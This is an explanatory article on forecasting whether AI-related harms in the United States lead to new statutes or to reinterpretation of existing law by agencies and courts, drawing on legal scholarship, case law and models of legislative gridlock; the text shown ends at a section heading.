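# Forecasting Which AI Harms Get New Statutes and Which Are Handled by Reinterpreting Existing Law

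## Two ways the law responds to a new harm

When a new technology causes a new kind of harm, a legislature may write a law about it, or officials and judges may apply an existing law. Artificial intelligence has produced clear examples of both in the United States. After software made it easy to fabricate realistic sexual images of real people, Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a federal crime to publish such images without the person's consent and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service and broadcasting, addressed software that imitates a person's voice on the telephone without a new statute. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) holds that a cloned voice is an "artificial" voice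 under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so a caller generally needs the recipient's consent to use one.

Each route has a drawback. The FCC ruled less than three months after opening its inquiry because the statute and the people who enforce it were already in place, but that 1991 law is about telephone calls and doesn't apply to a cloned voice in an online video. Congress could create a removal duty that no earlier law contained, but it had to pass a bill through both chambers to do so.

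### Who makes the law

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In Congress, a bill normally has to pass a committee, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then get the president's signature. Each of these stages is a veto point, where a person or body can stop the bill, and most bills fail at one of them. Legislators also have plenty of other business, so a harm can go unaddressed for years until a focusing event, a sudden and widely reported instance of it, puts it on the agenda.

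State legislatures can also pass statutes, even when Congress has not acted. Congress can later displace those statutes, which lawyers call preemption. A federal statute can displace state law entirely or leave parts of it intact, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). How much state law survives depends on how the federal statute is drafted.

A legislature gives an agency a field to oversee and the powers to oversee it. Besides the FCC, the agency that comes up most often with AI is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices. Where Congress has granted the authority, an agency can issue rules, which are general requirements that can bind people much as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) stresses that agencies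 must follow set procedures to make rules, usually including publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Guidance is a less formal manual or statement that explains how the agency reads the law. It does not bind companies, but they tend to follow it. In an enforcement action, the agency pursues a particular company for breaking a statute or a rule, and the rest of the industry reads the complaint to learn what the agency considers illegal. The FCC's decision on cloned voices was a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what an existing statute covers. The FTC told the same inquiry that it was using all the tools at its disposal on AI, as agencies generally do while they wait for a legislature to act.

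Each state also has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue under state consumer protection law and some federal statutes, including the 1991 telephone law. Twenty-six attorneys general had urged the FCC to read that law as covering AI voices.

Courts interpret statutes and rules, and they also make law, called common law, by deciding one case after another. A statute overrides common law where the two conflict. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2003) points out that a parliament can always choose not to act, but a court with a dispute before it has to decide, however badly the old categories fit. In 1955 an English court had to decide when and where a contract accepted by telex, a typed message sent by wire, took effect. Acceptance by telephone and acceptance by post had different rules, and telex was instantaneous like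 a call but written like a letter. The court chose the telephone rule, though Bennett Moses thinks there was a good argument for the postal rule.

Many private disputes over a new harm reach court as tort suits, in which an injured person seeks money from whoever caused the injury. Tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of its principles. To win a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, causing a legally recognized injury. Under product liability law, the Congressional Research Service explains, a commercial seller is generally liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. A design-defect claim is a product liability claim alleging that a product's design, rather than a mistake in making one unit, made it unreasonably dangerous.

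### Four kinds of legal problem

Most inventions cause the law no difficulty. Killing someone with a novel device, for example, is still murder under existing law. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) used the history of railroads, in vitro fertilization and computing to distinguish four kinds of problem that arise when an invention does cause difficulty, and AI now provides examples of all four.

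One response is to pass a special law. This is needed when a technology makes new conduct possible, people want it banned, limited or encouraged, and no existing law does that. Sexual deepfakes were such a case. According to *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*, a notice from the National Association of Counties, federal authorities had no statute strong enough to compel platforms to remove the images. It is hard to see how anyone could have read the Act's 48-hour removal deadline into an older law.

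Uncertainty arises when a law exists but nobody can say for sure whether it covers the new conduct. Before 2025, a federal law let people sue anyone who had disclosed intimate images of them, but it did not mention images made or altered by computer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, it is not settled whether the law covers such images. Better drafting cannot remove all such doubt. As Bennett Moses remarks, a lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to define "mother" to account for one woman carrying another's genetic child.

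A law can also apply clearly and still cover too much or too little. The FCC conceded that some AI-generated calls neither deceive nor annoy their recipients, but held that the consent requirement still covers those calls. In Bennett Moses's terms, the 1991 law is over-inclusive for those calls and under-inclusive for the cloned voice in the video, if its purpose is to protect people from fake voices.

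Obsolescence occurs when a rule outlasts the reason for it. *Structuring Techlaw*, by the law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard (2021), works through the standard AI example, which is how speed limits apply to self-driving cars. A limit set because human drivers react slowly may be unnecessary for a car that reacts faster, but a limit set to save fuel is as useful as before.

The route depends partly on the problem. Agencies and courts are well suited to resolving uncertainty, since they only have to say what the words mean. Filling in a missing duty usually requires a legislature, because an agency cannot make rules without a grant of power. Poor fit can be handled by either route. When businesses moved their records onto computers, the printouts fell outside the exception that let business records into evidence, and many courts adjusted the exception. Reinterpretation failed for genetic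 discrimination. In 1995 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said in its compliance manual that the Americans with Disabilities Act protected workers whose genes put them at risk of a future illness. The Supreme Court later read the act as covering only present disabilities, which Bennett Moses took as an implicit rejection of the agency's view. In 2008 Congress passed a separate statute on genetic information.

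Much of the difference depends on how the older law is worded. An existing legal basis is a provision already in force whose words can plausibly cover the new harm, as "artificial or prerecorded voice" could cover a cloned voice. The most flexible kind is a general duty, an obligation stated without reference to any technology, such as the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A technology-specific statute is the least flexible, because its reach depends on a definition of particular equipment or software. Crootof and Ard treat this as a sliding scale, using the example of a park rule that might forbid AK-47s, guns, weapons, or anything that might hurt other people. Narrower rules are clearer but become outdated sooner. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital tape, and the Act did almost nothing for them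 once copying moved to the internet.

### How officials choose

Bennett Moses's typology explains why people call for legal change but does not predict who will respond. Crootof and Ard come closer to predicting this because they start from the official who must act.

On their account, such an official faces up to three uncertainties, all of which arise with self-driving cars. The application uncertainty is whether a speed limit written for human drivers covers the car at all. The normative uncertainty is whether applying the limit serves its purpose. The institutional uncertainty is who should decide. A court can extend the rule but has no general power to make law, a legislature has the power but not the expertise, and a road safety agency knows more about roads than about robots. The official then leans toward either a permissive or a precautionary approach, often without noticing. This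 determines who has to organize politically to change the rules. It is the people the technology injures if it may spread until someone proves harm, and the companies that would profit from it if officials restrict it first. The companies are often fewer, richer and better connected.

Three responses remain: extend existing law by analogy, create new law, or reassess the whole regulatory regime, including which bodies are in charge. Crootof and Ard write that legal actors "overwhelmingly favor" extension. This is the closest their article comes to a forecast, and it deserves some caution. They give no count of cases, relying on an earlier chapter by the legal scholar Gregory Mandel and on plausible reasons, among them that lawyers are comfortable with familiar categories and that stretching a rule takes less work than writing one. The term "legal actors" also includes judges, agency staff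 and practicing lawyers, most of whom cannot pass statutes, so it would be surprising if they did not prefer extension.

Their point about framing is more useful to a forecaster. They borrow a classroom example from Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks students to imagine one body of law for houses, another for boats, and then the invention of the houseboat. Someone who sees an overlap will argue about which set of rules fits better, and someone who sees a gap will ask for new rules. Both descriptions are reasonable, so advocates pick the one that supports the outcome they want. A company's or campaigner's claim that no law covers some use of AI is therefore rather poor evidence of what the law is, though it is decent evidence of what the speaker wants.

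### What there is to forecast

A new statute is a law, federal or state, that addresses the harm or the technology by name or by definition. Reinterpretation is the application of an existing law, by an agency, an attorney general or a court, to a harm its authors did not have in mind. Nothing stops both from happening to the same harm, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Officials or courts apply existing law | They do not |
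|---|---|---|
| **A legislature passes a new statute** | Both | Statute only |
| **No legislature does** | Reinterpretation only | Neither |

A new harm may lead to neither a new statute nor a reinterpretation of existing law. People may get used to the technology, governments may dismiss the worry, or companies may make voluntary promises.

Timing also matters, since a harm can move from one cell to another. Judges acted first on railroad injuries. A Massachusetts court decided in 1842 that a railroad worker assumed the risks of the job, and the rule remained after power brakes and automatic couplers let the companies prevent many worker deaths. Congress did not act until 1893, when it required the equipment and took the assumption-of-risk defense away from railroads that did without it. With AI voices, senators had already introduced bills when the FCC ruled, and Commissioner Geoffrey Starks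 described using existing authority as work for "the interim."

A forecast therefore needs a date. It can then start from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. A base rate is easier to estimate for robocalls than for AI agents, systems that take actions such as buying, writing code or operating computers with little human direction. It is harder still to estimate for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which laws usually define by the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue.

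A forecast needs rules for what counts as reinterpretation. Reinterpretation has occurred once an agency issues a final rule or formal ruling or brings an enforcement action, an attorney general sues, or a court lets a claim under the old law go forward. A private complaint or guidance alone is not enough. A reinterpretation stops counting if a higher court rejects it.

Amendments are the most common borderline case, and their legal form doesn't settle whether they count as new statutes. The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act is formally an amendment to section 223 of the Communications Act of 1934, and the robocall law that the FCC reinterpreted is section 227 of the same act. An amendment counts as a new statute if it names or defines the new harm or technology, but not if it merely renews a program or adjusts its budget. Australia's 1984 amendment counts because it added computer programs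 to the "literary works" that copyright protects.

An agency rule counts toward a new statute if that statute orders the agency to write it, and as reinterpretation if it rests on an old statute, even if the rule is entirely about AI. The further rules on AI-generated calls that the FCC proposed in September 2024 under the 1991 law would therefore count as reinterpretation once final. FTC enforcement of the 48-hour removal duty counts toward the new statute because the duty is new, even though the FTC enforces it through its old powers over unfair or deceptive practices.

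A state statute counts as a new statute at the state level even if Congress has not passed one, so a forecast needs a separate probability for federal legislation. Congress may act long after the states do. NACo noted that nearly every state already had a law on publishing intimate images without consent when Congress made it a federal crime.

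## How agencies and courts extend existing law

Reinterpretation usually takes five steps. A harm appears, and someone reads an existing law to cover it. An agency or a plaintiff tests that reading with a rule or a lawsuit, and a court accepts or rejects it. If the court accepts it, others copy the argument. The FCC moved quickly on cloned voices, but many other attempts fail at various steps.

### From a harm to a test case

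The response to a harm can stall at the start if nobody with the power to act sees it as a legal problem they can solve. *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?* (Wallach, 2013) describes three diagnoses that officials can make: the law is adequate but nobody enforces it, everyone has been reading the law too narrowly, or no law covers the problem. Only the last diagnosis requires a legislature. The boundaries between the diagnoses are blurry, so an agency that cannot get a bill through Congress has a strong incentive to call its problem one of interpretation.

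Prosecutors and private plaintiffs, like agencies, look for a legal basis in existing statutes. In the 1960s, prosecutors used the Refuse Act of 1899, which Congress had passed to keep rivers clear for ships, against water polluters. The Nixon administration adopted their reading, and Congress superseded it with the Clean Water Act of 1972. Private plaintiffs revived a Reconstruction-era law against the Ku Klux Klan for purposes its drafters never anticipated.

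The search for an existing law that covers a new problem fails if no provision fits or if the law requires proof that nobody can supply. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) give the example of the Endangered Species Act, which bars federal agencies from actions that jeopardize a listed species. The Fish and Wildlife Service could have argued that the Act limits greenhouse gas emissions from oil and gas projects that need a federal permit, because melting ice threatens polar bears. It didn't make that argument, apparently because linking one well's emissions to the melting ice would have been too hard.

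A reading of a law gets tested only if someone is willing and allowed to bring a case. An agency may not want to. A private plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own, and may have signed away the right to sue by agreeing to arbitration. Occasionally, nobody can challenge a reading. In 2008, for example, the Treasury guaranteed money market funds using a fund that Congress had created to stabilize the dollar's exchange rate. Wallach says nobody seems to have had standing to object, so no court has ever ruled on whether this was legal.

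A new interpretation of an existing law spreads most easily when courts have accepted it, many similar plaintiffs can use it, and the statute sets damages for each violation. It can also spread before any court has ruled, as when companies follow consumer finance guidance or lawyers reuse one another's arguments in chatbot lawsuits. It spreads less easily when the test case settles, because a settlement creates no precedent.

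### When courts accept a new reading

Judges look first at the words of a statute when they review a new reading of it. Wallach expects judges of every interpretive school to reject a reading that the text clearly rules out. In 1954 the Supreme Court refused to let the FCC treat broadcast giveaway shows as illegal lotteries. The broadcasters had pointed out that the agency had already asked Congress for that power and failed to get it.

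Old statutes can often be read either to cover a new problem or to exclude it. Wallach argues that judges then wait for a new statute if Congress seems able to pass one. If Congress seems stuck, they are more willing to accept an awkward reading of the old statute as the second-best way to get something done. A sense of emergency also makes them more willing to accept such a reading.

Wallach uses this argument to explain two Supreme Court decisions that scholars had found hard to reconcile. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Court would not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco under its existing statute. Congress had by then passed several tobacco laws, and in 2009 it gave the agency that power by statute. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court held that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Clean Air Act, although Congress did not have them in mind when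 it wrote the law. Congress had passed very little legislation on climate.

The argument is plausible but hard to use for forecasting. It was developed to explain two cases, so those cases cannot also confirm it, and judges rarely discuss gridlock in their opinions. They do sometimes reveal their views in the courtroom. When a lawyer challenging the greenhouse gas rules predicted that Congress would respond to a ruling in his clients' favor, Judge David Sentelle replied that no sentence beginning "Congress will surely" is very convincing.

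### The Clean Air Act and greenhouse gases

Freeman and Spence argue that when Congress is gridlocked, agencies are strategic about applying old statutes to new problems. They stretch a statute when they expect the White House and the courts to back them, and they hold back when they don't, partly because even a gridlocked Congress can hold hearings and threaten budgets. When Freeman and Spence wrote, Congress had gone nearly 25 years without passing a major environmental statute, so agencies had to handle new problems with the statutes they had. Congress had passed an oil pollution law the year after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, but it left the old system in place after the far larger Gulf of Mexico blowout in 2010.

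Their main example is the Clean Air Act, which Congress last overhauled in 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President George W. Bush did not want to regulate greenhouse gases, so environmental groups and state attorneys general sued to force it to. After they won *Massachusetts v. EPA*, many people expected Congress to take over. The House passed a bill in 2009 to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, but the Senate did not. Bills to strip the EPA of its new authority also failed.

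EPA had to work with the existing Act. In December 2009 it formally found that greenhouse gases from new vehicles endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding obliged EPA to set emission standards for vehicles, which it did in 2010 after securing a pledge from the whole auto industry not to sue. EPA also read the Act to mean that once it regulated these gases from vehicles, the permit programs for factories and power plants had to cover them too.

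Those programs applied to any facility that could emit 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant." That is a lot of soot but very little carbon dioxide, so millions of apartment complexes, modest farms and other small sources would have needed permits for the first time. Congress could have fixed this by raising the thresholds, but it was deadlocked on climate. EPA raised them to 100,000 tons itself, in the Tailoring Rule.

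The Supreme Court struck down the Tailoring Rule in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). The majority held that an agency cannot rewrite clear numbers in a statute, and that a reading which forces it to do so is unreasonable. EPA lost little in practice because it could still require greenhouse gas controls at plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. According to Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion, those plants produced 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with the 86 percent EPA had sought to cover.

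Freeman and Spence's other example went more smoothly because the statute was worded more loosely. The Federal Power Act of 1935 requires wholesale electricity rates to be "just and reasonable," which leaves much more room for argument in a new market than a figure like 100 tons does. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission used that standard to introduce competitive pricing and make room for wind power. In 2014, an appeals court blocked the commission's order on paying customers who cut their consumption, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision two years later.

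### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

Since 2014 the Supreme Court has made novel readings of statutes riskier for federal agencies in two ways. The first is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political significance. The *Utility Air* majority was skeptical of agencies that claim to find in an old statute an "unheralded power" over a large part of the economy. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the doctrine by name and held that EPA had exceeded its authority in regulating greenhouse gases from power plants.

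The justices treated Congress's repeated failure to pass a law capping greenhouse gas emissions as a reason to stop the agency, whereas Wallach's argument suggests it should have made them sympathetic. Wallach did write that judges differ over how much friction in Congress is tolerable and over when inaction counts as a decision, and the Court's current majority tolerates a great deal of friction.

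The other change came in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For 40 years, under a case called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reading of a statute if the statute did not settle the question and the reading was reasonable. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, even when the statute is unclear. They may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive, and a statute can still leave a choice to the agency, often with a word such as "reasonable."

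It is hard to estimate how far the odds have moved, but they have moved more for some agency actions than for others. A bold reading of an old law, with large consequences, now faces both the major questions doctrine and the loss of judicial deference. The FCC's ruling on cloned voices faces mainly the second. It hardly raises a major question, because it added no new duty and applied the usual consent rule to a new way of making the same kind of call. But a judge who thinks "artificial voice" means something else need not accept the FCC's view merely because it is reasonable.

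Freeman and Spence, writing before these decisions, expected agency policies that survived in court to last, because industries would invest around them. The endangerment finding survived an appeal in 2012, but EPA revoked it on February 12, 2026, after 16 years, along with every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* says that EPA based the repeal solely on a new reading of its own authority, supported by the major questions doctrine. The agency's proposal had also disputed the climate science, but the final rule does not rely on that argument, according to JD Supra's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding*.

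EPA based the repeal on law alone, so if the courts agree that the Act never gave it this power, a later administration could not restore the finding without Congress. But *Loper Bright* also applies to repeals, so judges owe EPA's new reading no more deference than its old one. States including Massachusetts and California challenged the repeal in March. That case was still pending on November 19, as were challenges to a separate rule that withdrew 2024 emission guidelines for many coal- and gas-fired power plants, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

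An election can undo an agency's reinterpretation more easily than it can undo a statute, because a new president can appoint officials who interpret the existing law differently, while repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers. A court's own interpretation lasts longer than an agency's because lower courts must follow it regardless of who is president.

### Why more falls to states and private plaintiffs

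Both doctrines concern how far a federal agency's power extends, so neither does much to limit a state attorney general or an injured person. An attorney general who sues under a state consumer protection law, or a plaintiff who sues for negligence, claims no new regulatory power and asks the court to apply the law to one defendant. Courts never gave these litigants *Chevron* deference, so they lost nothing when it ended. If federal agencies become more cautious, or a new administration loses interest, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs will do a larger share of the work of extending existing law, even if they bring no more cases.

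One weakness of state law is that federal law can preempt it. Boulder County and the City of Boulder are suing fossil fuel companies under Colorado law for damage they blame on climate change. Suncor and ExxonMobil argue that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, bars claims over emissions from outside the state. The Supreme Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026. Jones notes that the justices may decide they do not yet have jurisdiction over the appeal, which would leave the preemption question open. If they side with the companies, a federal statute could block state suits over a harm that the federal agency has declined to regulate.

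### What federal courts have heard about AI

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) has the best count of court opinions applying existing law to AI. Yu and Hutson searched GovInfo, the federal government's official repository, for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning," and included only opinions with a search term in the first ten pages. The final search, on April 25, 2026, found 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The remaining 559 date back to 2006, and the number has more than doubled since 2023.

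The researchers sorted the opinions using a published list of AI policy problems, which they revised over five rounds of ten opinions each. OpenAI's GPT-5 then applied the final categories to the remaining opinions. When two people checked a random 50, agreement on the type of dispute was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Type of dispute | Opinions | Share of 559 | Example |
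|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | A plaintiff suing United Airlines files a response written with AI |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | Music publishers sue Anthropic over lyrics used to train its model |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | The FTC pursues Click Profit over claims that its AI found profitable products |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | A user accuses the dating app Bumble of scanning faces without consent |
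| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | Plaintiffs blame a railroad for relying on AI to monitor its tracks |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | A job applicant alleges that Workday's hiring software disfavors people over 40 |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | Plaintiffs accuse Meta of using AI to monopolize social media and advertising |

The largest group of opinions is mostly about people submitting AI-written documents to a court, so it is weak evidence of how the law treats AI elsewhere. Among the other 342 opinions, intellectual property accounts for 39 percent and consumer protection for 25 percent. The plaintiffs were individuals in 150 of these, companies in 138, and government bodies in only 21, so private parties were already bringing most of these cases in federal court. Companies were the defendants in 265.

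Yu and Hutson conclude that courts handle AI mainly through laws that predate it, producing "piecemeal" governance. This is not very surprising, because judges can only apply existing law and Congress has passed very little about AI. Their comparison with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and failures, is more informative. They used a March 2026 snapshot of the database, and one coder matched its categories to their own.

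The incidents and the court opinions cover quite different subjects. Intellectual property, the biggest subject of litigation about AI itself, has almost no counterpart among the incidents, where the nearest category contains two. System failures and safety problems make up 26 percent of incidents, and large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence another 8.5 percent, but neither category has a clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance account for 15 percent of incidents but under 4 percent of opinions, or about 6 percent excluding disputes over AI-written filings.

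These percentages are rough. The database covers incidents worldwide, and many of them injured nobody who could sue in an American court. A single category of incident can also lead to several kinds of lawsuit. Sexual deepfakes, for example, are classed as fraud and manipulation in the incident data but can lead to privacy, consumer protection or tort claims. The comparison is better for identifying harms that rarely reach a federal judge than for measuring how many victims go without a remedy.

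Yu and Hutson offer several reasons for the gaps. Large-scale disinformation may not match any existing legal claim. Algorithmic discrimination often causes small, separate injuries to many people, which makes a class action harder, and it is difficult to prove when the system making the decision is opaque. Yu and Hutson add that plaintiffs must often show intent, which is true of constitutional claims but overstated for employment suits, because federal employment law also allows some claims over unjustified unequal effects. Other cases end before the judge considers the harm, because the plaintiff lacks standing or agreed to arbitration, or because a statute gives the defendant immunity. As a result, lawyers choose claims where the law is clearest, and often sue over how a company collected data or advertised a product, even when the injury came later from what the system did.

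The search also missed opinions that refer to an "algorithm" or "automated decision system" rather than AI, and those that mention AI only after the tenth page. It left out state courts, which hear many tort and consumer protection cases, including suits by attorneys general. Settlements and cases without a written opinion do not appear, and one lawsuit can produce several opinions. The study therefore probably undercounts harms that lead to state tort claims, and it cannot provide a base rate for reinterpretation as a whole.

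### Whether general law is enough

The law professor Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the law is mostly ready for AI. Tort law compensates people for injuries, contract law enforces bargains and criminal law punishes fraud, whatever tools the wrongdoer used. People have greeted new technologies such as the printing press, elevators, comic books and video games with wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson argues that legal change in response to technology should instead be "rare, modest, and general."

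Dickinson gives several reasons to distrust special statutes. Legislators cannot know how a fast-moving technology will develop, so they write rules before the issues are clear. The companies with the most at stake, such as Google and Facebook, are well placed to shape the rules and can use them to keep out competitors. Detailed agency rules become outdated because the procedures for changing them are so burdensome. Judges decide one dispute at a time, so their mistakes are smaller, and later judges can correct them.

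This argument is about what legislatures ought to do and doesn't predict what they will do. Dickinson's history describes many legislatures that legislated anyway, and members of Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024. Still, the claim that general law suffices bears on the forecast, because the case for a new statute is weaker where existing law already gives victims a remedy.

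Yu and Hutson's opinions support Dickinson on deception. The FTC pursued companies that lied about what their AI could do, and the Securities and Exchange Commission accused firms of misleading investors about theirs. Neither agency needed an AI statute. The wrong was familiar and the victims could show a loss. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also helps Dickinson's case, because the immunity that ends many suits against online platforms comes from this special internet statute, which displaced general tort law.

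Other opinions fit Dickinson's argument less well. Many of the data protection suits rest on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which the state passed in 2008 to govern fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Suits over AI robocalls use the 1991 telephone law. Legislatures passed both as new statutes about a technology, not as the timeless general law that Dickinson has in mind, and they look like "existing law" only because AI came later. Without the Illinois act, people whose faces a company had scanned would have had to rely on older privacy claims, which often make it harder to prove an injury.

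The harms with no counterpart in the opinions are the hardest for Dickinson to explain. Some may be problems the law is right to leave alone, and others may have gone to state court. But general law mostly applies after harm has occurred. A negligence claim normally requires an actual injury, so a near miss or a serious risk is not enough, and courts cannot set up a general system for testing or certifying AI models. Yu and Hutson's initial list of policy problems included safety and certification, but they found no litigation in that category.

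## How a harm gets a statute of its own

A duty to test AI models before they hurt anyone would usually need a new statute. Legislators can rewrite a bill at every stage before it becomes law, so the statute may deal with a different problem from the one that prompted it.

### From a complaint to a signature

In 2019, Idaho passed a statute on software that some courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to flee or commit another crime if released before trial. Critics feared that the software would reproduce racial bias. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) follows the bill, House Bill 118, through its hearings and votes. Its sponsor was Representative Chaney, a Republican, and Jeff Clayton, who ran the trade association for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting it. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail,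 which the software was meant to help them do.

The original bill required proof that the tools were free of bias. In committee, one representative denied that they were biased, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys argued that money bail was the real unfairness. The bill narrowly passed the committee. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement and kept the transparency requirement, which was easier to agree on. Testimony about an earlier lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid program also won over some skeptics. Both chambers unanimously passed the amended bill, which opened all documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

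Although the complaint was about bias, the law addressed secrecy, and much of the push for it came from an industry that the software threatened. Forecasters should therefore look for businesses that a technology harms, as well as people.

In Congress, a bill also needs floor time, and many bills that hardly anyone opposes never get it, so their sponsors try to attach them to bigger bills. Spending bills are attractive, according to Ryan and Minkoff in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process*, because they have an extreme "reversion point," the situation that follows if nothing passes. Agencies run out of money if a spending bill fails, whereas the old law continues if an ordinary bill fails. Legislators may therefore accept a provision in a spending bill that they would have voted down by itself.

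### When problems, proposals and politics meet

Most harms never reach a committee. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health care and transportation policy. He described three streams that run mostly independently: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that experts and campaigners keep refining, and politics, which includes who holds power and how officials read the public mood. A law becomes possible when someone connects a problem to a ready proposal while the politics are favorable. Kingdon called this opportunity, which is usually brief, a window.

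*The origins of California’s gun violence restraining order law* applies this account to a 2014 statute that lets relatives or the police ask a judge to remove a dangerous person's guns temporarily. Researchers had published the proposal in 2013. In May 2014, a man whose family had alerted the authorities killed six people in Isla Vista. The killings seemed to show exactly the gap the proposal would fill, and the governor signed the bill four months later.

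Problems get attention either because a statistic worsens or because of a focusing event. Thomas Birkland limits the term to sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will attract, and he warns that policy change may not follow.

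Whether a disaster leads to new law depends heavily on the type of disaster. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, matched 15 laws and programs, all but one of them Californian, to the earthquakes that preceded them. The 1971 San Fernando earthquake led to laws on fault zoning, hospital safety and ground-motion instruments. Birkland could name only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with comparable influence on state policy. Congress created a national earthquake program in 1977 but did not create a wind hazard program until 2004.

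Birkland's explanation fits Kingdon's. A large community of engineers and seismologists had proposals ready for earthquakes, which kept striking the same state. Hurricane damage was more scattered, fewer experts pressed for change, and the remedies included unpopular limits on where people could build. But Birkland's list starts from laws and traces them back to events, so it leaves out earthquakes that led to no law and can't show what share of earthquakes lead to one.

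Studies that start from the events find less evidence that they lead to new policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries and found that those with more frequent or severe natural hazards than usual did not generally improve their disaster policies more than the others. This is only indirect evidence about legislation, because governments scored their own policies and the scores cover planning and preparedness rather than statutes. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, review other research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, while repeated experience of a problem more often does. They add that many laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programs, and such laws would not count as new statutes in a forecast.

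A focusing event, such as a mass shooting, is better evidence that bills will appear than that one will pass, and it is weak evidence of what a law will contain. *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting*, an article in The Conversation, examines more than 20,000 state firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws. State legislatures considered 15 percent more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Some of the laws that followed loosened gun restrictions, particularly where Republicans controlled the legislature.

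### Who can block a bill

Even when a policy window is open, a bill needs the support of particular people. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel modeled lawmaking as choosing a point on a line. Each politician has a favorite point and prefers policies closer to it. A policy changes only if every pivotal actor, meaning everyone whose consent the rules require, prefers the new policy to the current one.

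Suppose we score legal protection from 0 (no duties on technology companies) to 100 (very strict duties). An old law provided protection at 45, but a new technology falls partly outside its wording, so the actual level drops to 30. A bill would restore it to 45. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the 60th senator is pivotal. So are the member who completes a majority in the House and, ignoring veto overrides, the president.

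| Pivotal actor | Favorite position | Distance from present policy (30) | Distance from the bill (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60th senator | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| President | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Deciding House member | 60 | 30 | 15 |

All three prefer the bill, so it passes. But once policy is at 45, it can't move again, because the senator would block anything stricter and the House member would block anything weaker. The same is true of any policy between 40 and 60, a range called the gridlock zone.

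If the parties move apart, so that the senator's favorite is 25 and the House member's is 75, the zone widens to run from 25 to 75. The old law, at 30, is then stuck, although the president and the House would both like to change it. Krehbiel argues, according to Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, that the positions of these pivotal voters explain gridlock better than whether one party controls both Congress and the White House.

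Real bills cover several issues at once, and nobody can measure politicians' favorite positions this precisely. But the model still explains why a harm can be serious, widely known and unpopular without producing a law, and why an agency's reinterpretation can survive in a divided Congress. If an agency reads the old law broadly enough to move policy from 30 back to 45, no coalition exists to reverse the change, but all three actors in the original example would agree to pull policy back if the agency moved it to 90.

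Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, add that the effect of a fixed rule drifts as the world changes, as in the drop from 45 to 30. Legislators who expect drift have a reason to give an agency discretion instead of fixing every detail in the statute. The agency might prefer 50 to 45, but legislators may mind that less than being stuck with a rule that has slipped to 30. Callander and Krehbiel show that supermajority voting and agency discretion, each unpopular on its own, can together make policy less vulnerable to outside change. Their result comes from a mathematical model, not a test against actual statutes, but it suggests that a law about a fast-moving technology will often leave the details to an agency. Since *Loper Bright*, Congress has had more reason to grant that discretion expressly.

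### When a court ruling provokes a statute

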